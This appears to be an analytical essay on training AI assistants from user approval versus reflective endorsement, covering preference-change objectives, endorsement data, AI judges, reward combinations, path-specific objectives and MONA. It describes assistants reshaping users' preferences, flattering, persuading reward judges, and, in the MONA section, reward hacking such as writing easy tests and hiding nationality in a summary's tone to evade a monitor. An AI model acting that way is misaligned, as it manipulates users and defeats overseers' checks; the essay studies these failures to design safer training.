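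Averaging over many users reduces this problem but may not remove it, because lucky users may not raise their verdicts as much, on average, as unlucky users lower theirs. If the two effects balanced, luck would add noise without changing which advice scored best.

Suppose an assistant can recommend a bold plan that fails 30% of the time or a safe one that never fails. A user who judged only the quality of the advice would rate the bold plan 0.7 and the safe plan 0.6. Suppose real users instead rate the bold plan 0.8 when it works and 0.1 when it fails, for an average of 0.59, just below the safe plan's 0.6. Training on the first user's ratings would multiply the odds of recommending the bold plan by 2.7, again with β at 0.1, while training on real users' ratings would slightly reduce them. The assistant would learn to be too cautious, even though nobody was deceived.

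Showing users more of the consequences wouldn't necessarily help. In the gambles, the students also rated a decision more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. The earlier discussion of hindsight ratings gave a reason to show customers what the other dishwasher would have cost them, but when the alternative's result depends on chance, that information adds a second source of luck to the rating. The students were judging strangers, so the experiments don't show how strong the bias would be in people judging advice about their own lives.

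### An ideally informed self

Philosophers have tried to define a person's good in a way that doesn't depend on ignorance or luck. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, sums up a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, with complete knowledge of their own body, mind and circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and no errors in reasoning about how to reach their ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were about to be in A's position.

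In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. The fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, even knowing he would find them unappealing. The question is what the informed self would want for the real Lonnie, which may differ from what it would want for itself. For example, an all-knowing self needs no more information but may still want the real Lonnie to look for some.

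This is a better standard than a survey because A+ would know that a bad result was only bad luck, what Mary's other plan would have been like, and that Alice's assistant soothed her health worries because doing so raised its reward.

Consulting A+ might still not undo an assistant's influence. In Railton's account, Lonnie's interests depend on facts about him, including his existing tastes and the new ones he could acquire. An assistant that changes someone's tastes changes some of those facts. If it talks a user out of wanting a café, even a fully informed version of the changed user might see no reason to want one again.

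Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that such an adviser makes sense. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, one of her two main objections is that I may not care about what my ideal adviser cares about. The adviser needs empathy to understand how my bluntness hurts my friends, and if I lack empathy, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to me.

The other objection concerns choices between very different lives, such as one of sympathetic attention to others and one of deliberate insensitivity. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

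Norlin replies that Rosati has not proved such an adviser impossible. He adds that her objections apply only to *full* information, and that a standard based on what a person is capable of knowing might avoid them. A developer could hope to approximate only this weaker standard, because people can learn facts such as the café user's figures, but nobody can experience every life they might lead.

To use an idealised judge's endorsement as a reward, a developer would need a predictor of the judge's answer, perhaps an annotator or a reward model. Training would then favour replies that receive a favourable prediction, which may differ from the judge's actual answer. In Railton's account, water is good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, and his ideal self's preference only reflects those facts. A persuasive argument for milk could change the predictor's answer, but it wouldn't change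 the fact that Lonnie is dehydrated and needs water.

The predictor's mistakes would also be hard to discover, because a forecast about a television can be checked against the television, but A+ can't be observed. If the predictor gave security slightly too much weight, it would attribute cautious wishes to the ideal selves of all users, and the assistant would discourage users' plans on the grounds that their ideal selves would object. Sugden makes a similar objection to attempts to work out what people would choose if they were free of error. He denies that there is good psychological reason to think that people have stable hidden preferences of this kind.

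The obvious alternative is to inform the real user as fully as possible and then ask. But Railton notes that giving people the information may alter the interests it was meant to reveal. He suggests that we might work out A+'s wishes from a series of small changes in belief, but admits this depends on the "big 'if'" that the order of the changes doesn't matter. If the order does matter, an assistant could affect what a user concludes on reflection by choosing which facts to raise first, without saying anything false.

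A user might also ask why a hypothetical self should overrule them. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people can choose how much authority to give the attitudes of such hypothetical beings. A developer who builds a prediction of those attitudes into a reward makes that choice for the user.

### When help creates its own approval

Each version can become circular, because an assistant's help may produce the preferences that later approve of it. Carroll and colleagues make this precise by letting the person's way of evaluating things change along with the rest of the world. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind in period $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each state its own reward function. If $e_t$ is what happens in period $t$, a developer could add up the rewards over $H$ periods in at least three ways:

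$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(e_t),\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(e_t),\qquad U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(e_t)$$

In the first sum, the original self judges everything; in the second, the final self does; and in the third, each self judges the period it lives through. Consent in advance is close to the first sum, and judgement in hindsight is close to the second.

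A two-period version of the café story shows how they diverge. The assistant can either help the user test the plan, which leaves the user's wishes unchanged, or talk the user out of wanting a café, which takes effect from the second period. The invented scores below show how each self would value each option in each period.

| | Original self, who wants a café | Changed self, who has been talked out of it |
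|---|---|---|
| Help test the plan | 5 | 1 |
| Talk the user out of wanting it | −2 | 8 |

The original self prefers help with the plan, by 10 to −4 over the two periods, while the changed self prefers having been talked out of it, by 16 to 2. But the changed self exists only if the assistant talks the person out of the plan, so what the assistant learns depends on which self judges it.

| Who judges | Help test the plan | Talk the user out of it |
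|---|---|---|
| Original self | **10** | −4 |
| Whoever exists at the end | 10 | **16** |
| Each self in its own period | **10** | 6 |

Persuasion scores higher under the hindsight rule because it creates a more enthusiastic judge. The user who got help with the plan is still the original self at the end and rates that help 10, while the persuaded user rates the persuasion 16.

The third rule gives the right answer here only because the example is short. Over four periods, persuasion scores 22 and leaving the person's views alone scores 20, much as converting Bob to conspiracy theories produced more total reward after a few steps in the first section. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one irreversible change of mind. If the average reward available after the change is higher than any available without it, the rule always favors causing the change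 when the horizon is long enough. In this example, the average is 8 after the change and 5 without it.

The same numbers also fit a story in which many people would side with the changed self instead of the original one. Suppose a student wants only to be drilled for an exam, and her tutor can either do that or get her interested in the subject. The original student gives drilling 5 and the other lessons −2, because she finds them a waste of time. Once she has become interested, she gives drilling 1 and the other lessons 8. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, changing the story without changing the mathematics can make an influence look desirable or sinister. The scores may therefore not contain enough information to identify the right judge.

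They compare eight possible objectives, including the three above. Each either permits influence that people could reasonably object to or is so cautious that the best course is often to do nothing.

### A limit on the whole course of influence

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, starts from the view that assistants can't avoid influencing what people want. It therefore treats endorsement as a limit on a whole course of influence, not as a score to maximise. The assistant tries to improve the person's estimated well-being, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. For a course of events $\tau$ that ends at time $T$, the constraint for reflective endorsement is

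$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back with their final preferences, $\theta_T$. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The constant $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the developer will accept.

With a limit, the assistant gains nothing by making the user more enthusiastic once dissatisfaction is low enough. In the café example, persuasion would get no extra credit for scoring 16 instead of 10. But it would still be allowed, because the final self is still the judge and, having been persuaded, has no complaint.

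A separate constraint on influence has to deal with that by comparing the person's expected preferences under the assistant with those under a reference policy, such as minimal intervention. The difference must stay below a ceiling at every step, and the sum of the differences over time must stay within a budget. A further constraint would rule out winning approval with a false claim, because it requires that the assistant not increase, on average, factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences.

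The budget limits how much people change, regardless of whether the change is good for them. Suppose the limit is 20 units, and a shift in preferences counts again for each week it lasts. A brief enthusiasm for conspiracy theories that shifts someone's preferences by 5 units for three weeks uses 15 units, which is within the limit. A lasting interest in checking sources that shifts them by only 1 unit uses 52 in a year, which exceeds it. A patient tutor whose teaching had a lasting effect would exceed the limit in the same way.

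The paper partly addresses this by letting the reference policy vary. For an educational assistant, the reference could be a human tutor instead of no intervention. The paper also acknowledges that no intervention is a poor standard where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. But choosing a reference means deciding which influences are acceptable. The paper leaves that choice open, along with how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. It clarifies what a developer would have to decide, but it reports no experiments and so doesn't show that the approach works.

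### Can anything break the circle?

A developer could ask users why they endorse the help, and count only verdicts with good reasons. This should catch many false beliefs. If someone is grateful to an assistant for exposing a plot by the neighbours, a grader can check whether there was a plot. The check would be less useful for the woman with the sick father, who could cite her real pension and promotion but would be repeating the facts the assistant chose to emphasise. Models in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, so the people they influenced would usually have had reasons to give. The rule would also exclude sound judgements from users who can't explain them, and it would reward an assistant for giving people arguments that impress the grader.

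The developer could also disclose the influence before asking for the verdict. Thomas could see both descriptions of the operation side by side. If he still wanted it, his consent would mean more than before. If he changed his mind each time he reread them, the developer would know not to rely on his answer, though not which answer was right. Disclosure also makes covert tactics less likely to be rewarded, since people may resent them.

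Disclosure would help Alice less. She could learn how her assistant had soothed her worries and still be glad, because she would be judging the disclosure with preferences the assistant had changed. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who thought an AI had written a reply trusted it less but were influenced just as much. Those people were told about the author rather than a tactic, but the result is a reason not to assume that a warning restores independent judgement. Disclosure also requires someone to know what the influence was. The therapy model trained by Williams and colleagues mostly described its harmful advice as being for the user's good, so an assistant's own account might not reveal the influence.

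Requiring agreement at several times addresses Alice's case more directly. Her original self would have rejected the result, so the assistant would get no reward for her later contentment. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict form of this, in which every self the person could become must consider the assistant at least as good as having no assistant. In the café example, suppose both selves value having no assistant at 0. Helping with the plan passes because the two selves give it totals of 10 and 2, while persuasion fails because the original self gives it −4. But if the changed self thought testing the plan was a small waste of money and gave it −1 per period, helping would fail too, and the assistant could do neither.

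Requiring agreement would also block the tutor who gets the student interested, since her original self objects. It might solve this to ask her whether she is willing to have a teacher change what she cares about, instead of having her score each lesson. Carroll and colleagues note that their model doesn't explicitly include people's preferences about how they themselves change, and suggest adding them. This would distinguish a student who chose an inspiring tutor from a café user who only asked for help with a plan. It would still depend on consent given in advance, so it would matter who described the change and how.

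The last option is to compare users with similar people who did not have the assistant. If a developer gave it to a random half of those who signed up, they could see from the other half how people's wishes develop without it. People in that half could also judge the results for users without having been influenced by the assistant themselves. If those who started with the same plans as the café user thought that most of the assistant's users had given up something worthwhile, the users' own contentment would look less like a discovery and more like an effect of the conversations.

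But a difference between the groups shows only that the assistant changed people, which doesn't mean it wronged them. People who have never been interested in a subject may see no value in spending years on it, just as people who have never believed in a conspiracy see none in researching it. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the reward is tied to how people would have developed anyway, the assistant isn't trained to help them develop better. The comparison group is also influenced by friends, advertisers and perhaps other assistants. And the comparison gives only a group average, so it can't show whether a particular user who gave up on a café was talked out of it or reconsidered on their own.

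## How scarce is endorsement data, and what can stand in for it?

Even after defining endorsement, a developer would need verdicts to train on, and these are much harder to collect than hearts or thumbs-ups. Meta trained its reward model on 100,000 hearted replies. According to Han and colleagues, users leave about one heart per 1,000 messages, so collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. A popular chatbot handles that volume anyway, and users give the hearts for free.

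Suppose the developer instead wants 100,000 considered verdicts and pays for a follow-up interview a year after each conversation. At $10 each, the interviews would cost $1 million, and the verdicts would arrive a year late and come only from people who answer. The $10 figure is invented but plausible. *PRISM-X* brought back people who had rated chatbots in 2023 to rate new ones two years later, and paid them £12 an hour. Sessions averaged 52 minutes, so each cost about £10.40.

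A large company could afford this, although the interviews would cost far more than the training. Han and colleagues used 256 processors for a day or two to train each version of their model. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that costs $12,000 to $25,000 per version. The developer might need far fewer than 100,000 interviews, because people can express regret and give reasons in an interview, whereas a missing heart usually means nothing. Money would help less with the other obstacles.

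### Late, partial and hard to trace

Waiting a long time for feedback leaves mistakes uncorrected. OpenAI noticed within days that its April 2025 update was sycophantic, but a company that relied on users' verdicts a year later would have found out in April 2026. Waiting doesn't guarantee a final verdict either. *Constructive Alignment* treats endorsement as relative to the time of evaluation. A café owner, for example, might regret an assistant's help after one year and endorse it after three.

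Many people will never say whether they endorse the help they received. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 of the original 1,500 participants, or 35%. At that rate, the developer would have to contact about 283,000 people to get 100,000 interviews. Missing answers distort the results most when the advice itself affects who responds. Suppose 60% of a blunt assistant's users endorse its help, compared with 50% of a flattering one's. The blunt assistant's users all answer the survey at the same rate. Among the flattering assistant's users, 40% of the contented ones answer but 10% of the disappointed ones do, because most of the disappointed users have closed their accounts. The survey then shows 60% endorsement for the blunt assistant and 80% for the flattering one, so the reward favours the flattering assistant even though fewer of its users endorse its help.

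A verdict on a whole year of help also can't be traced to particular replies. An interviewer could show the user one old conversation and ask about it, but a randomly chosen conversation would usually be routine. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude.ai, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality. At that rate, 100,000 interviews about random conversations would include about 76 such cases.

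Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to select conversations that had probably led to some action. Their browser extension asks people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately, then checks their email for a related message, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. If the email and the conversation share enough words, the extension shows the conversation again and asks for a new rating.

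Eight people used it for two weeks. Of their 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 of them. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Participants earned between $40 and $100, so each pair of ratings cost roughly $5 to $11, though the payment also covered a daily diary.

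This shows that people can revise their opinion of an answer after using it, but the evidence is thin. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.045). Gebreegziabher and colleagues also point out that a matching email doesn't prove that someone followed the advice. They didn't train a model on the ratings, but a model trained this way could learn to avoid the second rating. If it talked a user out of a trip, no confirmation would arrive, and nobody would ask the user to reconsider the advice.

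A one-year verdict probably arrives after the developer has replaced the model it concerns. Old verdicts can still be useful. *PRISM-X* trained a small Llama model on ratings that people had given to chatbots in 2023, and two years later the same people preferred the trained model to the original. But those ratings recorded immediate approval, and the training also made the model more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Old verdicts also can't cover tricks that only the newer model has learned.

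### Asking people to reflect first

Some ratings may not express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common on complex questions about values, and that developers should establish whether annotators' answers are real preferences before deciding how to combine them. One remedy is to help people think before they rate, which avoids a long wait for their later judgment.

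*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this with 30 participants. In one study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour in a simple game where a computer-controlled character picks apples on a grid divided into four orchards with different owners.

1. The participant watched a few varied examples and explained whether the character had behaved respectfully in each.
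2. A language model guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), it guesses that the character should stay in its own orchard, then asks whether picking up garbage or stealing apples matters too.
3. The participant responded, could judge the examples again, and then explained a case that the system was unsure about.
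4. A language model read the whole conversation and predicted the participant's judgement of new cases.

In the other study, nine people went through the same process for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The table shows how often each method predicted people's judgements correctly. The figures for the apple game weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%.

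| What the predictor learned from | Apple game | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Explained examples and reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| 30 labelled cases from the same person | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labelled cases from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The last two rows are for small neural networks trained on labels without explanations. Reflection helped in both studies, but in the car dilemmas, where people agreed with one another more, the plain labels worked better. The labels were also quicker to collect, since people could label 30 cases in about seven or eight minutes, while the dialogues took 16 to 18 minutes on average.

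The dialogue may have produced part of the improvement by changing participants' minds. They labelled the test cases afterwards, and several had revised their definition of respect because of the system's suggestions. If the system suggests that garbage matters and the participant comes to agree, the transcript becomes a better guide to their later labels. An assistant that ran such a dialogue about its own advice could raise its reward by suggesting considerations that favoured that advice. A developer could have a separate model ask fixed questions instead, but the choice of questions would still affect the verdict.

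Reflection also can't supply missing facts. The café user might think hard about reply A and still not know about the weak figures it left out. Blair and colleagues studied a game and a set of dilemmas and left tests with language-model assistants to future work.

### Stated priorities

A developer could instead ask users what they value and reward replies that fit. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined how well people's stated values match their ratings of replies, using the 2023 data that *PRISM-X* later built on. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven qualities, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models, usually comparing several answers to the same prompt.

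Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after accounting for other features. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with lower ratings. The researchers built a text measure for each quality, such as counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. Ratings from people who said a quality was important to them did not reliably depend more on the matching measure.

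Most of the text measures were poor, so this doesn't show that people misreport what they want. For example, the count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found a reply. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did favour models that others considered strong on the qualities they themselves valued.

Specific requests were more informative about concrete features. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less weight to length. Asking users whether they want the assistant to argue when a plan looks weak might therefore be more useful than asking how much they value honesty, though the study didn't test this. Even so, no kind of personal information improved the accuracy of predicting which reply someone would prefer by more than 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%, while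 a better model of people in general added 1.11 points.

These results concern immediate ratings, which nobody asked the participants to reconsider, so they don't settle whether stated priorities predict endorsement. Someone who puts accuracy first and then gives a high rating to a long, weak answer might, on reflection, stand by the priority and lower the rating.

A reward for meeting stated priorities would still be easy to game if a rater or reward model had to judge replies by how they seemed. Longer replies seemed more factual to people, so a model could satisfy a user who wants accuracy by writing more. The priorities also do little to distinguish users, since factual accuracy and helpfulness both averaged about 89 out of 100 in importance.

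### A small sample of real verdicts

A few thousand interviews could be enough to correct a signal that is easier to collect, such as thumbs-up ratings. In an invented example, users are interviewed a year after giving a thumbs-up. Of those who liked the assistant's help with code, 80% still endorse it, but only 45% of those who liked its praise for a risky plan still endorse that praise. A developer could train a reward model on both the ratings and the interviews, so that it gave such praise a lower score even in the millions of conversations with no follow-up interview.

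There is some evidence that training on human judgements helps a small model predict them. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers people's preferences about adverts in chatbot answers. In two tests with three possible answers, including a tie, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on such preferences predicted new ones correctly 50.5% and 55.8% of the time, compared with 48.1% and 50.3% for the best model without that training. The gains are modest, and people gave their preferences without first living with the advice.

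A reward model trained on a small sample will also learn more about users in general than about any one of them. Chen and colleagues found evidence of stable differences in what people reward. But when they estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.02). The typical participant had only six conversations, and few users would sit through six interviews. The model might therefore learn that people often regret giving up time with a sick parent, but struggle to identify a user who would rather have the pension than that time.

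The model in training could also exploit features that happened to accompany endorsement in the sample. If people had endorsed replies that asked about rent and staffing, it might learn to ask those questions and then ignore the answers, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye.

### AI judges

A language model can also predict a user's verdict directly from the conversation and some facts about the user. This takes little compute and no waiting, so the developer can get a prediction for every reply. But AI judges have trouble predicting even people's immediate reactions to a result.

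*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four judges could predict which parts of personalised research reports users had disliked. The judges had the same background material as the users, including papers and highlights, plus six worked examples, but they did no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. To make the test hard, the researchers had included liked items that resembled the disliked ones in style.

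*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared the assessments of an LLM judge, which had a summary of each person's listening history, with the opinions of 47 listeners. For 17% of the episodes, the judge rated the recommendation a good fit but the listener disagreed. These errors matter most in training because they reward replies the user would reject.

AI judges do better at ranking whole models than at predicting individual judgements. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant and ranked the four chatbots overall much as people had. Its accuracy on individual judgements was far below the limit set by people's own consistency. An overall ranking can help a company decide which version to release, but a reward has to score single replies.

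Adding judges may not help much, because they can make the same errors. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight judges was about as accurate as the best single judge. Predicting endorsement should be even harder, because the judge would also have to foresee what happens to the user and how the user's views change.

A model trained on a judge's predictions could learn to persuade the judge. It might end each reply by explaining how the advice serves the user's deeper goals, whether or not it does. Even a phrase like "but you know best" sometimes swayed the judge in Sharma and colleagues' reward-model test.

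### Written standards

A developer can write down what people would generally endorse and have a model grade replies against that text, rather than predict each user's verdict from scratch. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution contains passages that could serve this purpose. In one, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". It notes that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, but that this changes if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

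A written standard applies to every conversation, including the rare ones that a survey would miss, and outsiders can read and object to it. But a grader applying the passage on reliance still has to predict what the person in the conversation would endorse.

Other passages describe things a grader can only partly observe. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. A grader can tell from the transcript whether Claude showed this, but usually not whether the person later called a friend. A model trained on the grader's scores might learn to mention friends and family in every emotional conversation.

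Anthropic also writes, "We want people to leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off". Taken alone, this is a standard of immediate approval. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people felt worse for a while after discussing a personal problem, so a grader applying the sentence literally would mark down such conversations. The constitution also warns against flattery and against serving short-term interests at long-term cost, so the grader has to decide how much weight to give each passage.

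More precise rules would leave the grader less to decide. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but it generally prefers to cultivate the model's judgement. It warns that if training enforced a rule such as always recommending professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might come to care more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs.

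Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues argue in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and they recommend basing them on human rights law. That might clarify some of the terms, but a grader couldn't use it to determine whether a particular user wants the code written or wants to learn how to write it. Anthropic cautions that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". No published study seems to have tested whether users later endorse help that meets the constitution's standard.

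### What fresh verdicts can and cannot catch

Any substitute gives the developer a predictor of endorsement, which is still a proxy. The predictor can look excellent before training and fail afterwards, because training makes the assistant give more of the replies that the predictor overrates.

Suppose a predictor is right about 999 of every 1,000 replies from the starting model. It scores these replies 0.60, and 60% of users endorse them. The remaining reply uses a trick that earns a score of 0.95, though only 30% of users would endorse it. Under the tilting formula from the first section, training with β at 0.1 raises the share of trick replies from 0.1% to 3%, and training with β at 0.05 raises it to 52%. In the second case, average predicted endorsement rises from 60% to 78%, while actual endorsement falls to 44%.

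Interviews with users of the trained model would quickly expose this failure, and 100 answers would be enough to tell 44% from 78%. The developer has to ask about the new model's replies because the old model's replies contained almost no examples of the trick.

Rare harm is much harder to find this way. If endorsement fell from 60% to 10% among 2% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would drop by one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the developer would need about 38,000 interviews for each version of the model, costing $380,000 per version. If the developer knew who the affected users were and interviewed them separately, 20 interviews per version would be enough.

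Fresh verdicts also can't reveal errors that the users share. A user who still believes in an imaginary conspiracy will endorse the help that confirmed it, and Alice will endorse her bad diet. Their interview answers would match the predictor's output, making the predictor look reliable. Interviewing people who never used the assistant, or checking users' beliefs against the facts, might expose the problem. The new interviews will also miss people who have left the product, as the old ones did.

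A predictor that disagrees with a user isn't always wrong, because the user may not have a settled view. The developer could interview some people twice to see how often their answers change.

The interviews also have to stay out of training to serve as a check, unlike the thumbs ratings that OpenAI both trained on and counted in its A/B tests. A developer who retrains on one batch of interviews needs another batch, from different users, to test whether the retraining helped.

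## Can the signals be combined, or training limited, so that the bad incentives shrink?

Thumbs ratings are plentiful, while considered verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. A developer who has some of each can combine them in a weighted sum, or set a minimum for one and rank replies by the other. The developer can also change what training rewards, or keep a signal out of training and use it only to check the result. Each approach weakens some of the incentives described so far, but still depends on someone correctly judging whether a reply serves the user.

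### Weighted sums and minimums

Let $w$ be the weight on approval and $1-w$ the weight on endorsement. In the café example, reply A, which praises the plan, has an approval score of 0.90 and an endorsement score of 0.30. Reply B, which shows the weak figures, has 0.70 and 0.75. Flattery wins when

$$0.90w + 0.30(1-w) \;>\; 0.70w + 0.75(1-w)$$

This simplifies to $0.20w > 0.45(1-w)$, so A scores higher than B when $w$ exceeds $0.45/0.65$, or about 0.69. Reply C, which talks the user out of the plan, never scores highest because B scores higher on both signals.

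A developer could therefore give approval well over half the weight and still favour the candid reply. But A would remain fairly common. At equal weights, B scores 0.725 and A 0.60. With β at 0.1 and equal starting shares, the tilting formula from the first section gives A 21% of replies after training, compared with 88% when approval was the only reward.

The figure of 0.69 also applies only to this conversation, and a weighted sum that blocks the worst flattery can still reward a lot of mild flattery. Suppose a milder compliment raises approval by the same 0.20 but lowers endorsement by only 0.05. The weighted sum then favors the compliment once approval has more than 20% of the weight.

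If the developer instead sets a minimum endorsement of 0.6, only B qualifies, and it wins whatever weight approval has. Meta's researchers proposed a similar rule, which would reward hearts only for replies that already scored high on helpfulness.

The protection depends on the endorsement score, which the developer can only predict during training. If the predictor overrates A by 0.30, A reaches the minimum. If the developer then ranks the permitted replies by approval, A beats B, and its poor endorsement no longer counts against it. With an error of 0.29, A would still fall below the minimum. If the predictor instead underrates B by more than 0.15, no reply is permitted.

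Training also makes replies that benefit from errors of this kind more common. Suppose the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the starting model can word its praise in thousands of ways. About one wording in 740 would pass the minimum by chance. If the developer discards everything below the minimum and trains on approval with β at 0.1, praise makes up about 1% of the trained model's replies. If β is 0.02, which lets training move the model much further from its starting point, praise makes up 97%.

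Approval and savings are easier to collect than endorsement, and combining them can sometimes replace it. Approval overrates reply A and savings overrate reply C, so adding them partly cancels the errors. With savings rescaled so that $60,000 counts as 1, equal weights give A 0.62, B 0.73 and C 0.70. B scores highest for any weight on approval between about 0.45 and 0.68. But this works only because the two errors run in opposite directions. If C had talked the user out of the café charmingly enough to earn 0.70 in approval, it would have scored highest, at 0.85.

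### Removing credit for changing the user

A developer can stop training from giving credit for certain ways of raising the score, instead of adding a better signal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for *delicate* parts of the world, where a good reward is hard to write down and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Its main examples are a person's preferences and political beliefs.

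Ordinary training scores an action $a$ by the result $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the delicate part as it will be after the action. A path-specific objective uses

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part as it would have been after some default action $\bar a$. The action still gets credit for everything else it brings about.

In the section on outcomes, the fitness coach scored higher by persuading a user to switch her goal from a marathon to a daily walk. With coaching, she had a 30% chance of running the marathon. Under a path-specific objective that treats her goal as delicate, the developer scores both coaching and persuasion as if she still wanted to run it. Suppose a user who heard the case for walking but kept her original goal would have a 5% chance of running the marathon. Coaching then scores 0.30 and persuasion scores 0.05.

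The path-specific objective gives a system no incentive to change the delicate part, but it doesn't tell the system to keep that part unchanged either. In a small test, the delicate part was a person's position. An agent could take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but the person blocked the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river. An agent with the path-specific objective took the long path, but if the person ended up in the river by accident, it used the short one.

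Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system earn credit for users' loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

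They still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive is enough only when accidental influence is mostly harmless, a condition the paper calls stability. The paper gives the example of someone who is most interested in content that also happens to be radicalising. A recommender could radicalise this person just by predicting clicks well.

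Advice raises a further problem because it affects outcomes almost entirely through the user's state of mind. If a developer treated that whole state as delicate, an assistant would get no credit for explaining a café's weak figures. The developer could instead protect the user's goals but not their beliefs. This would remove the coach's incentive, but the careers assistant that kept a woman away from her sick father by dwelling on her pension would still have its own. It could steer her choice without changing her goals, by selecting which facts she considered.

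The calculation also requires knowing what the user would have wanted after a different reply, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, for effects lasting more than one step, even experiments can't determine this without further assumptions. A developer could approximate the answer by recording the user's goals at the start and using them throughout. But that would also hold Derek to his original ambition of becoming a poet after he had come to hate the life.

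### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Another way to limit training is to stop later results from affecting the reward for earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this method at Google DeepMind and called it *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). An overseer who looks ahead supplies part of the reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores step $i$ by its own reward plus the rewards that follow, often with less weight on later ones:

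$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA uses only

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. If an early step secretly makes a later test easier to pass, passing that test adds nothing to the early step's reward. The early step gets extra reward only if the overseer thought beforehand that it was a good idea.

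Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the two tasks with language models, they gave both methods the same rewards at each step.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests that poor code could pass | More thorough tests and better code |
| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide on it | Hiding nationality in the tone of the summary | Deciding without nationality |
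| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera and scoring twice | Pushing in one box |

In the programming task, the model wrote both tests and code, and another language model judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training therefore achieved a high measured reward, but the code did badly on a separate set of tests. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. This instruction may have affected what it learned.

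In the loan task, the correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model given ordinary training learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced its performance. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. The monitor almost never objected to either model's summaries.

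### How MONA differs from user approval

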